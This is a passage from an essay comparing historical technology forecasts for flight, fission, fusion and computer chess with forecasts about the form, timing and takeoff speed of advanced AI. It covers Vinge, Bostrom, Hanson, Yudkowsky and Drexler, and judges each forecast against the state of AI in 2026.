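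H. G. Wells predicted dates more accurately than any of them. In his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), a scientist learns to release atomic energy in 1933, and the first atomic engine enters industrial use in 1953. A small Soviet reactor began supplying electricity in 1954. Wells was much less accurate about the weapons. His atomic bombs keep exploding for years after they land, whereas a real one releases nearly all its energy in an instant. He was probably lucky with the dates, and nobody in 1914 had a good reason to trust them over those in other novels.

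The best-known denial came from Ernest Rutherford, whose laboratory had made many of the main discoveries about the nucleus. On 11 September 1933 he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that hopes of power from the atom were moonshine. Reports of his words differ. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), in *Nature*, reports that he called such hopes "the merest moonshine". The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reports him as saying that experiments had proved them to be moonshine. The version that Badash and colleagues quote limits the claim to what could be done "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".

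That version fits his other known views. In about 1930 he suggested to a defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country, and in 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could produce them with little energy.

Rutherford was also right about the methods he knew. When a proton split a lithium nucleus, the reaction released about 17 million electronvolts of energy. But only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus, and physicists had to accelerate each one to around a million electronvolts. They therefore used roughly six million times as much energy as the reactions released. Better aim would not have made up the difference in any reasonable time, so power from the atom depended on someone finding a different reaction.

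That autumn, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, was thinking about Rutherford's remark. In the memoir *England 1933-1938* he recalls realizing, while walking through London, that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. If an element absorbed one neutron and released two, each of those could set off another reaction, and a large enough lump of it would release energy on an industrial scale.

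This was the right principle, but Szilard did not know which element would work. Restricted Data, a blog on the history of nuclear weapons, describes the patent he filed in 1934. In one scheme, carbon and beryllium pass single and paired neutrons back and forth, so each reaction leads to only one more. In another, beryllium turns one neutron into two, but the reaction uses up energy instead of releasing it. An earlier draft had a passage mentioning uranium and thorium, which Szilard removed, but even there he did not suggest that uranium would split in two.

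Beryllium failed, and so did indium, Szilard's next candidate. In the last days of 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent in secret, and asked to withdraw it. That month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. A barium nucleus has a little over half the mass of a uranium nucleus, so the uranium must have split. When the news reached Szilard in January, he cabled the Admiralty to ignore his letter.

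Physicists could easily have discovered fission earlier. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium without realising it, and thought they had made new elements heavier than uranium. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but almost nobody took her seriously. If Fermi had tested her idea, fission could have been discovered four years sooner. A forecaster studying trends in 1933 could not have predicted how long physicists would misread their results.

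After the discovery of fission, opinion still varied on how likely a chain reaction was. According to If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, Fermi at first called it a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, said he meant 10%. Less than four years later, on 2 December 1942, his team started the first reactor in Chicago. This shows that "remote" was a misleading word for 10%, though a single success is not enough to show that the estimate itself was bad.

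Physicists who accepted that a bomb was possible still pictured it wrongly. In the letter he drafted for Einstein to send to President Roosevelt in August 1939, Szilard warned that a boat could carry a bomb into a port, but that the bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft. In the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of the rare isotope uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. Bohr was closer to the truth about the effort required. He had said in April 1939 that making a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country, and the United States eventually spent $2 billion.

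### Fusion power

Fission surprised physicists, but they understood the basic reaction behind fusion power decades before they tried to build a fusion power station. The astrophysicist Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that stars shine by turning hydrogen into helium, and wondered whether people would one day do the same. In 1934 Mark Oliphant, Paul Harteck and Rutherford fused heavy hydrogen in the laboratory, though they used far more energy than they released. The United States tested the first full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1952.

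In August 1955, Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided over the first Geneva conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, gave the most famous date for fusion power. TIME's *The Atomic Future* (1955) reports that he expected fusion to be producing useful electric power by 1975 and considered this a conservative estimate. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, answered that fusion was a long-range project and that uranium would remain the standard fuel for some time, barring an unforeseen breakthrough.

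In his opening address, Bhabha made a somewhat weaker forecast than the one TIME reported. He predicted that within two decades someone would find a way to release fusion energy under control. Experimenters were producing small amounts of controlled fusion by the late 1950s, so a lenient judge could call that forecast correct. But he also said that success would solve the world's energy problems for ever, which makes sense only if he had power stations in mind.

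He reasoned partly from the fact that fewer than fifteen years had passed since Fermi's reactor, which gave him a base rate from a single case. Fission needs only enough uranium of the right kind, suitably arranged, with something to slow the neutrons, whereas fusion needs a gas at around 100 million degrees, held together long enough for its nuclei to collide and fuse.

*The 2nd International Conference on Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy* notes that only Bhabha's opening address at the 1955 conference mentioned fusion, because governments kept the research secret. In *Harnessing H-Power*, a newspaper report from that week, the British laboratory director John Cockcroft confirmed that Britain was working on fusion. The IAEA, the United Nations' atomic energy agency, records that fusion joined the agenda at the second conference in September 1958. In January of that year, Cockcroft had said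 he was 90% certain that neutrons from a British machine called ZETA came from true high-temperature fusion, but within months his colleagues found that they did not.

Later official dates slipped as well:

| Source | Goal | Target date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhabha, 1955 | Controlled fusion power | 1975 | 20 |
| US government plan, 1976 | Demonstration power plant | 1990 to 2005, depending on funding | 14 to 29 |
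| US Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, 1980 | Demonstration power plant | About 2000 | 20 |
| ITER, an international experiment, 2006 | First operation | 2016 | 10 |
| ITER, 2024 | Start of research | 2034 | 10 |

Supporters of fusion can partly blame low funding for the missed dates. The 1976 plan set out several budgets, and the lowest was not expected to produce a power plant at all. US spending later fell to around that level or below, so nobody tested the plan's earlier dates. But Bhabha attached no funding condition to his forecast, and ITER has slipped by 18 years despite receiving many billions of euros.

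A wait that never gets shorter is not always a sign of bad forecasting. If success had the same small chance every year, the expected wait would stay at twenty years for as long as people kept failing. But fusion planners had lists of machines to build, so their expected wait should have shortened as they built them.

The physics even supplied something that singularity forecasters lack, which is a known threshold. John Lawson, an engineer at Cockcroft's laboratory, worked out in 1955 how dense and hot the gas must be, and for how long, before fusion releases more energy than the gas loses. Physicists now multiply the three quantities together:

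density × temperature × confinement time

Between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, the best magnetic machines increased this product about 10,000-fold, doubling it roughly every 2.3 years. By the end of that period it was about half of what a self-sustaining reaction requires. A forecaster who extended the trend would have expected the remaining doubling by about 2000. Instead the trend stalled, because the next step needed a much larger machine, and governments have spent decades agreeing on, funding and building ITER. So even a steady trend that has nearly reached a known threshold can give a date that is wrong by decades.

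Researchers also understood the fusion reaction better than they understood how to build a machine for it. Bhabha suggested starting fusion with particle accelerators or shaped charges of ordinary explosive, but neither became a leading method. Most of the money went to magnetic machines, but a laser experiment was the first to release more fusion energy than it delivered to its target. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a target and got 3.15 megajoules out, though the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

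At the end of 2026, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. Private companies have announced earlier dates for doing so than governments have. Helion, for example, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028.

Fission power, unlike fusion, already existed, but its growth was still hard to forecast. TIME also reported that Britain planned to get 40% of its electricity from fission reactors by 1975. The actual share that year was about a tenth.

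### Computer chess

Herbert Simon, who made the 1965 forecast about all human work, predicted with Allen Newell in 1958 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. In 1968 the best programs played like ordinary club members. That year David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match by 1978, and he won the bet. A computer first beat a reigning world champion in a match in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. Simon and Newell were right that it would happen, but it took nearly forty years instead of ten.

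They were further off about what the machine would be like. In 1950, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had described two ways to program a computer to play chess. It could examine every possible continuation to a fixed depth, or it could follow only the promising ones, as a strong human player does. Shannon thought the exhaustive method would be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side meant evaluating about a billion positions, and even at a million a second, which he considered very optimistic, each move would take more than 16 minutes.

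Newell and Simon preferred selective methods that resembled human thought. With their colleague Cliff Shaw, they wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Douglas Hofstadter went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), guessing that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and might sometimes get bored with the game.

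Deep Blue could evaluate up to 200 million positions a second, so it could have evaluated Shannon's billion positions in five seconds. It also used a library of openings, extra search along critical lines, and an elaborate scoring system that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. But most of its strength came from the kind of search that Shannon had dismissed, and it could only play chess.

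By the early 1980s, a forecaster could have predicted roughly when a computer would reach the world chess champion's level. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, had his program Belle play against copies of itself that searched to different depths. Each extra half-move (one turn by one player) added roughly 200 points to its rating and required about six times as much computing. If computing power doubles every two years, a sixfold increase takes 5.2 years, so ratings should rise by about 39 points a year. The best program of 1978 was rated about 2050, and Kasparov was rated about 2800 in 1997. At 39 points a year, closing that 750-point gap takes about 19 years, from 1978 to 1997.

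The exact match is a coincidence. Each extra half-move adds less as the search gets deeper, and Deep Blue's special-purpose chips made up for the shrinking gains. Still, people who watched the ratings in the 1980s could make much better forecasts than Simon and Newell.

In chess, playing strength grew roughly with the logarithm of computing power. Vinge called this rule Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law and imagined that it might prevent a singularity. Computers still became the best chess players, because the human champion's skill stayed fixed and hardware kept improving for long enough.

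The selective approach eventually succeeded too. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and it beat the strongest conventional program of the time while examining about a thousandth as many positions a second. Simon and Newell were therefore roughly right that a program could play well by considering a few good moves, but they predicted poorly which approach would work first.

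### The four histories compared

| | Whether | When | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Cayley was sure in 1809; Newcomb argued against practical flight in 1903 | Cayley expected it soon and Wilbur Wright, in 1901, after about 50 years; it came in 1903 | Cayley foresaw wings, tail and engine, but the Wrights had to work out control |
| Fission | Vernadsky called atomic power inevitable; Einstein and Bohr doubted it | Vernadsky allowed for anything up to a century or so; the first reactor ran in 1942 | Szilard foresaw a chain reaction, but almost nobody foresaw that uranium would split |
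| Fusion | Most physicists since the 1950s have expected it | Bhabha expected it by 1975; no plant supplies a grid in 2026 | Physicists knew the reaction early, but not which machine would work best |
| Chess | Simon and Newell were sure in 1958 | They expected it by 1968; it came in 1997 | Many expected human-like or general intelligence; fast search won |

People who were confident that a technology would arrive did not reliably know what form it would take. Cayley was confident about flight and described much of the aeroplane correctly, but Vernadsky was just as confident about atomic energy and knew nothing about fission. Simon and Newell had a definite but mistaken idea of how the chess machine would work.

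Knowing what form a technology would take did not settle its date either. Physicists understood fusion far better in 1955 than anyone had understood fission in 1935, yet a fission reactor was running within seven years, while fusion power has still not arrived after 71. One reason is that people who know a technology well know which problems remain, but often underestimate how long those will take to solve. Once physicists had found the right fission reaction, a country at war could manage the remaining engineering.

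Small errors about form also mattered more in some cases than in others. The Wrights' method of control made little difference to what aeroplanes were for, but in chess the method changed the consequences almost completely. If Hofstadter had been right, the machine that beat Kasparov in 1997 could also have done other kinds of intellectual work, and its victory would have been much more important.

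### Remembered cases and hindsight

These four cases are famous partly because somebody was badly wrong. Suppose experts call 100 inventions impossible or very distant, and they are wrong about 10. If people remember half of the mistakes but only 2% of the correct judgements, they will remember five mistakes and about two correct judgements. Someone who knew only the remembered judgements would think experts were usually wrong, even though they were right about 90 of the 100 inventions.

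People easily forget doubts that proved correct, because nothing happens afterwards to remind them. The United States spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft and then gave up. Few people now remember the engineers who said it would not work. We also tend to remember the predictions that came true. Several novelists wrote about atomic weapons before 1939, but we remember Wells, whose dates turned out to be close.

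Retelling also makes the forecasts seem worse, and the events more surprising, than they were. Wilbur Wright's "not within our lifetime" became a thousand years, many repeat Rutherford's remark without its condition, and people blame Kelvin for a sentence he may never have written.

Hindsight also affects how we judge the routes. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how a historical episode ended rate that ending as more predictable than people who do not, and hardly notice that this knowledge has influenced them. Badash and colleagues report that when Frisch told Bohr about fission in January 1939, Bohr struck his forehead and exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!" He felt that physicists should already have seen it. Yet three years earlier, with the same evidence about how tightly nuclei hold together, he had called useful nuclear energy increasingly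 remote.

Szilard's patent looks visionary for a similar reason. We know which parts came true, so we read those and skip the paired neutrons and the beryllium. Restricted Data argues that a physicist in 1934 could reasonably have dismissed the whole document, and that Szilard's real advantage came later, when he understood at once what fission made possible. A reader who knew the patent well replied on the blog that this gave Szilard too little credit, because Rutherford himself had suggested in 1920 that paired neutrons might exist. But even if Szilard's guesses were respectable, nobody could have picked out the correct ones before 1939.

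Four cases are also too few to show how often such forecasts miss. Wilbur Wright (flight in fifty years), Bhabha (fusion by 1975) and Simon and Newell (a computer chess champion within ten years) were all wrong by about three decades or more. Even if half of all such forecasts came within ten years of the truth, there would be a one in eight chance that three chosen at random all missed by more than that, and these three weren't chosen at random.

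## Predictions of the form advanced AI would take

By December 2026 AI systems had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics and were doing part of the work of AI research. Nobody had built AGI by the stricter definitions, but AI had advanced enough for people to check many of the predictions of Vinge, Bostrom, Hanson, Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. All five were confident that machines would one day outdo people, but they disagreed about what those machines would be like and how suddenly they would arrive.

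### Machines, brains and biology

In 1993 Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence (AI, networks, human-computer interfaces and biology), but most people thought only of AI. Vinge expected amplifying human intelligence to be much easier than building AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems and engineers could add to the brain without first working out what it is. He thought people were already amplifying their intelligence, mostly without noticing, whenever someone made information easier to find or share. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test.

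Vinge expected developing AI software to involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would probably come only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. He thought the final step might surprise even the researchers, who would have been "just tweaking some parameters".

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a similar list of routes, which *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* gives as AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Bostrom was more willing than Vinge to rule routes out. According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, he thought interfaces unlikely to produce superintelligence. Biological enhancement might produce a weak form of it, and cleverer people could also speed up work on AI and emulation.

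In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom wrote that programmers might build AI by borrowing a few principles from the brain, working out a design from mathematics, or using enormous computing power to make up for what they did not understand. He preferred the mathematical path because it would force them to understand what they were building. To emulate a brain instead, technicians would freeze it, slice it thinly, scan the slices and run a model of the connections on a supercomputer. This would take very advanced equipment but no deep new theory.

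Bostrom thought human-level AI was very likely if science continued to progress, with superintelligence following soon after. But he had no strong opinion about the date and wrote that "we don't know which of them will get there first".

### Emulated workers or AI services

Hanson chose brain emulation as the route to advanced AI. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by brain emulations, or "ems", which would think like the people they were copied from but could run faster and in many copies. He had informally asked AI researchers how far their own fields had come towards human-level ability in the past twenty years. A typical answer was 5 to 10% of the way, which at a constant pace means a total of 200 to 400 years to reach human level. Emulation could be quicker because copying a brain doesn't require understanding how it thinks.

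In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson argued that brain emulations, or ems, would arrive suddenly even if other software improved slowly, because a partial emulation is of little use but a working one can replace a person in almost any mental job. He also thought that brains combine their knowledge unusually well, while programmers build ordinary software from separate modules. This makes the software smaller and quicker to write, but it also goes out of date sooner. He therefore expected ems to take back many jobs that people had already lost to computers.

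In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected advanced AI to take the form of a growing collection of services, each focused on a task such as translation or engineering design. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do anything a general intelligence could. He argued against picturing a superintelligence as a single mind with goals of its own.

Drexler had two main reasons for expecting advanced AI to take the form of services rather than a general agent. The most direct way for AI to speed up its own progress is to automate research and development, which does not require any system to rewrite itself. He also thought that a general agent would be riskier and harder to build than a set of services, and would offer nothing valuable that the services could not. He still thought general agents were possible, and warned that advanced services would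 make dangerous agents fairly easy to create.

### One sudden system or many gradual improvements

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether a single AI project could rapidly outgrow everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts; "foom" is their word for this sudden growth.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements secret until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because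 tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson argued that a winner can pull further ahead if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and less far if competitors can copy one another, share standards or need one another's products. Farming and industry had produced less lopsided victories than the origin of life, mainly, he thought, because information had become easier to copy.

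Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list but added "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor's output improves its ability to produce more. A better AI system may itself be a better engineer, while a better computer mouse only helps an engineer a little. His preferred precedent was the human brain, which gave one species control of the planet.

Vinge had not committed himself to either a hard or a soft takeoff. In 2005 he saw reasons to think a hard takeoff plausible or even likely, and suggested that it might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup, or at the climax of an arms race. He hoped for a soft takeoff, and thought that amplifying human intelligence might help researchers keep up with events.

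The argument resumed in 2021 between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* describes how Christiano expected investment in AI and its abilities to grow together, without huge jumps. He thought that by the time AGI arrived, AI would already have transformed much of the world and economic output would have been growing wildly for several years. Yudkowsky expected a much more abrupt change.

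### The route that AI took

The leading systems of 2026 are large neural networks. Their developers train them first to predict text, and then with examples and rewards. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and neither implants nor genetics has made anyone superhumanly intelligent.

Vinge and Bostrom both listed AI as a possible route, but they deserve only modest credit, because anyone who lists four or five routes has a good chance of including the right one. Their more specific claims are a better test. Bostrom was right to doubt brain-computer interfaces, at least so far. Vinge expected amplifying human intelligence to be easier than pure AI, and so far he has been wrong. Amplification may also not be a lasting alternative to AI. For example, Vinge proposed entering teams of people and programs in chess tournaments, and for some years such teams beat programs playing alone, but a human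 partner now adds little or nothing.

Vinge (2005) came closer in a talk to computer engineers. He said that computers might at last be powerful enough for neural networks and other methods borrowed from biology, and that programming might become a matter of training or teaching. Seven years later, a neural network won an image-recognition contest, which persuaded most of the field that the approach worked. However, Vinge also mentioned evolution, embryology and sociology as models for programming, so he guessed the general direction well but did not forecast language models.

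Today's systems combine two of the AI paths Bostrom described, borrowing a few principles from the brain and using enormous computing power. He had called both undesirable because programmers could succeed without fully understanding what they had built. His warning was useful even though he did not know which path would succeed.

Hanson became more confident in his forecast about brain emulations ("ems") after the book came out. In the book he gave at least a 5% chance that his analysis would usefully inform future situations, or at least 30% if his main assumptions held. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen* he raised the unconditional figure to 80%, mainly because he thought it "crazy" to expect one team to discover a few insights and suddenly create AGI. His more precise claim, however, covers only the period after ems become as cheap as an ordinary worker. Language models cannot refute that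 claim, since ems could still arrive later, but they make it less likely that ems would find much work. Hanson expected brains to stay ahead of artificial software at many tasks for a long time, and research mathematics would have been a natural example.

Four years after making his forecast, Drexler judged in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but found that one general system could translate, summarise and write code. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

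*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that Drexler neglected foundation models, the large general networks that developers adapt to many uses, and that readers came away expecting developers to train a new model from scratch for each task. One commenter there thought AI was becoming more unified. Since then, companies have built agents that carry out long tasks on their own, so customers evidently see a value in them that Drexler did not. He was right about how AI would speed up its own development. AI systems now write code and run experiments for AI companies, and METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

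Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right about the form AI would take. In 2008 Hanson spoke well of Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense facts by hand, because he thought a mind needs a vast amount of knowledge. Language models do need that knowledge, but they learn it from text through one fairly simple training method, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view that general methods would matter more. But Yudkowsky had also criticised the hope of building intelligence without understanding it, which is roughly how companies built today's models.

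In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that recent evidence favored his side of the debate. AlphaGo Zero had learned Go without studying human games, and within three days it surpassed the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. This showed that a simple method could quickly overtake years of accumulated human skill, but it showed this only for one game with fixed rules.

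No company has yet gained a large lead over the others. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's best model at the time scored 166 points on an index that combines many tests, and Anthropic's scored 164. Companies may have larger leads in models they have not released, but the public evidence fits Hanson's expectation that competitors would copy one another.

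| Forecast | Record by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge: amplifying people is easier than pure AI | AI is far ahead | Wrong so far |
| Vinge: programming may become more like teaching | Developers train neural networks on examples | Right |
| Bostrom: interfaces are an unlikely route | They have not led to superintelligence | Right so far |
| Hanson: ems will do much of the world's work | Nobody has emulated a human brain | Open, but less likely |
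| Hanson: no single team will suddenly take over | Leading companies are close together | Right so far |
| Yudkowsky: a self-improving system will leave everyone behind | AI speeds up research, but no system has done this | Open |
| Drexler: AI will speed up AI research without rewriting itself | AI does part of the work at AI companies | Right |
| Drexler: specialised systems will provide most services | General models provide many of them | Mostly wrong |

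### The order in which abilities appeared

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known claim about which abilities would come first. He wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is fairly easy to get a computer to match an adult on an intelligence test or at draughts, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless, although they are very complicated, because evolution has been improving them for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract thought, in his view, is recent and feels hard mainly because we are not very good at it.

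Many people also expected AI to learn to do creative work late. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne named creative intelligence as one of three main obstacles to automation, along with social intelligence and skilled handling of objects. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey of researchers, the median estimates were that AI would be able to drive a truck by about 2027, write a bestselling book by 2049 and produce publishable mathematics research by 2060.

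Research mathematics came much sooner than forecast. The researchers of 2016 had expected it 33 years after truck driving, but it arrived before the date they gave for trucks. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October 2026. The conjecture is a central one about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers from 1859. *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who thought that most mathematicians were feeling grief, though some were exhilarated.

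Other professional work has proved harder for AI. Epoch AI has been testing models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, recall that AI failed every task when a senior researcher tried to automate his own job in February. By October the best two models scored 65% on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 82%, but that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

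A model can score 82% and still never meet the standard, because one serious fault can make a piece of work unusable. If a task has ten independent requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it will meet all ten 60% of the time. A modest improvement on each requirement could therefore raise the share of acceptable work from a small minority to a majority.

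The economist Jason Furman, who used to run the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks AI is already more useful than Epoch's result suggests. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimated that about ten people with AI could now do most of what his staff of 35 did. This is his own judgement, and many former colleagues disagreed with it. The estimate is also compatible with Epoch's finding, because the ten people would choose the questions and correct the mistakes.

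Creative work has not come last, but AI has not mastered it either. Programs were producing striking pictures and passable verse by 2022, years before they could prove important theorems. The Remote Labor Index sets a higher standard. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, many in design, architecture, video or audio, and tests whether the results are as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index began and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

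Moravec's paradox explains part of this order. AI can do research mathematics but still cannot match people at ordinary physical work. Sexton (2025), in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, found that robotics was advancing more gradually than chatbots, because a useful robot also needs spatial reasoning and dexterity. The paradox explains perception less well, since computers could recognise speech and everyday objects usefully by the mid-2010s, a decade before they could do research mathematics. It also does not explain Epoch's results, because planning a research project requires no physical skill.

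Mathematics probably differs from Epoch's tasks in how easily a computer can check the answer, since nobody has an automatic test for whether a report picked out the right findings. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an essay from Redwood Research, relies heavily on this distinction. It predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, about half the time, software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if they were easy to check and needed few new ideas. It put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%.

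The term AGI is vague and poorly suited to a system as uneven as Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, mentions that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls the system "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Most earlier forecasts treated human-level AI as a stage that a system reaches all at once, so they did not allow for one that outperforms mathematicians but is unreliable with charts.

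### Good dates and good descriptions

The people who best predicted when advanced AI would arrive were mostly not the ones who best predicted its form. A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* gives Drexler significant credit for having long forecast a singularity in 2026, but argues that he was wrong about its form. Although the singularity had not happened by early December of that year, his date was much closer to the recent surge in AI than most researchers' dates were. Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 also looks far better than it did ten years ago. But he expected scientists to get there largely by scanning the brain and working out its methods in detail, and developers did not build language models that way.

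Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and respondents could choose several. Among respondents from AGI conferences, who gave the earliest dates, 46% chose whole brain emulation, compared with none of those from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers. The conference group's dates now look better, but it was much more likely to choose an approach that has contributed almost nothing.

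These cases show that a forecaster can get either the date or the description of advanced AI roughly right for reasons that have little to do with the other. Kurzweil based his date mostly on the falling price of computing, which helped every computer-based route. However, a handful of people and one survey question cannot show that good dates and good descriptions never go together.

### Takeoff speed is still open

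Progress so far has matched Hanson's gradual picture, but this is weak evidence about what happens once AI can do most of the work of improving itself, which is when Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump to begin. Vinge's version of a hard takeoff, which might come without obvious precursors, looks less likely now that AI has had several years of them. AI could still advance gradually until a sudden final stage.

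Christiano's version has not been confirmed either. He expected very fast economic growth before AGI, but AI has had little effect on total output. If AGI arrives before that changes, he will have been wrong about an important part of the takeoff, though growth would have time to speed up first if AGI takes another decade.

Economists can explain why growth is slow now without ruling out fast growth later. *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), a Chinese translation of a *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article, compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Machines may do some tasks almost instantly, but people still have to do the rest at their usual speed. Jones expects this to slow AI's effects without preventing them. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and he thinks growth could exceed 5% once AI has automated nearly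 every weak link.

The arithmetic is simple if we assume that automated tasks take no time. When AI does a share *f* of the work, the whole job can go at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. In this invented example, AI takes over another tenth of the work of AI research each year:

| Year | Share of the work that AI does | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 times |
| 1 | 60% | 2.5 times |
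| 2 | 70% | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 80% | 5 times |
| 4 | 90% | 10 times |
| 5 | 100% | No limit set by people |

Automation proceeds at a constant pace, but most of the speed-up comes in the last two years. Someone with data from only the first two or three years could reasonably call the takeoff soft. In practice, a shortage of computing power for experiments might limit the speed-up even in year 5, and the last tenth of the work may be much harder to automate than the first. The present speed-up of about two is compatible with either outcome.

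Well-informed people therefore still disagree. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports the economist Anton Korinek's warning that fully automating AI research could set off an explosion of growth within three years. Jones considers both an acceleration and business as usual possible over the next 25 to 30 years. Both men now work at Anthropic, so a large gap in their knowledge of current systems is unlikely to explain the difference. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two professions differ mainly in their starting beliefs, in which case new test scores would do little to bring them closer to agreement.

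### How much early forms reveal about later ones

Conclusions about today's AI systems do not necessarily apply to later ones. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI companies were spending heavily to train particular skills into their models, such as using a web browser or building a spreadsheet, and that this training would prove pointless if models soon learned on the job as people do. On this view, the systems that eventually match people at everything may work quite differently from the language models that preceded them.

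Computer chess is a good precedent for a change of method, since AlphaZero beat the best conventional program twenty years after Deep Blue by working differently. AI research may also change course for a reason that did not apply to chess. If AI systems take over most of the research, they may find designs that people would not have tried. They might even make brain emulation practical, in which case emulated brains would follow superhuman AI instead of leading to it.

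But early forms of AI still give some evidence about later ones. The models of 2026 recognisably descend from those of 2020, with more computing power and much more training by reward. Companies have also designed chips, built data centres and hired staff for neural networks, so a replacement would have to be much better to justify the cost of switching. If AGI is near, there is also little time to find a replacement.
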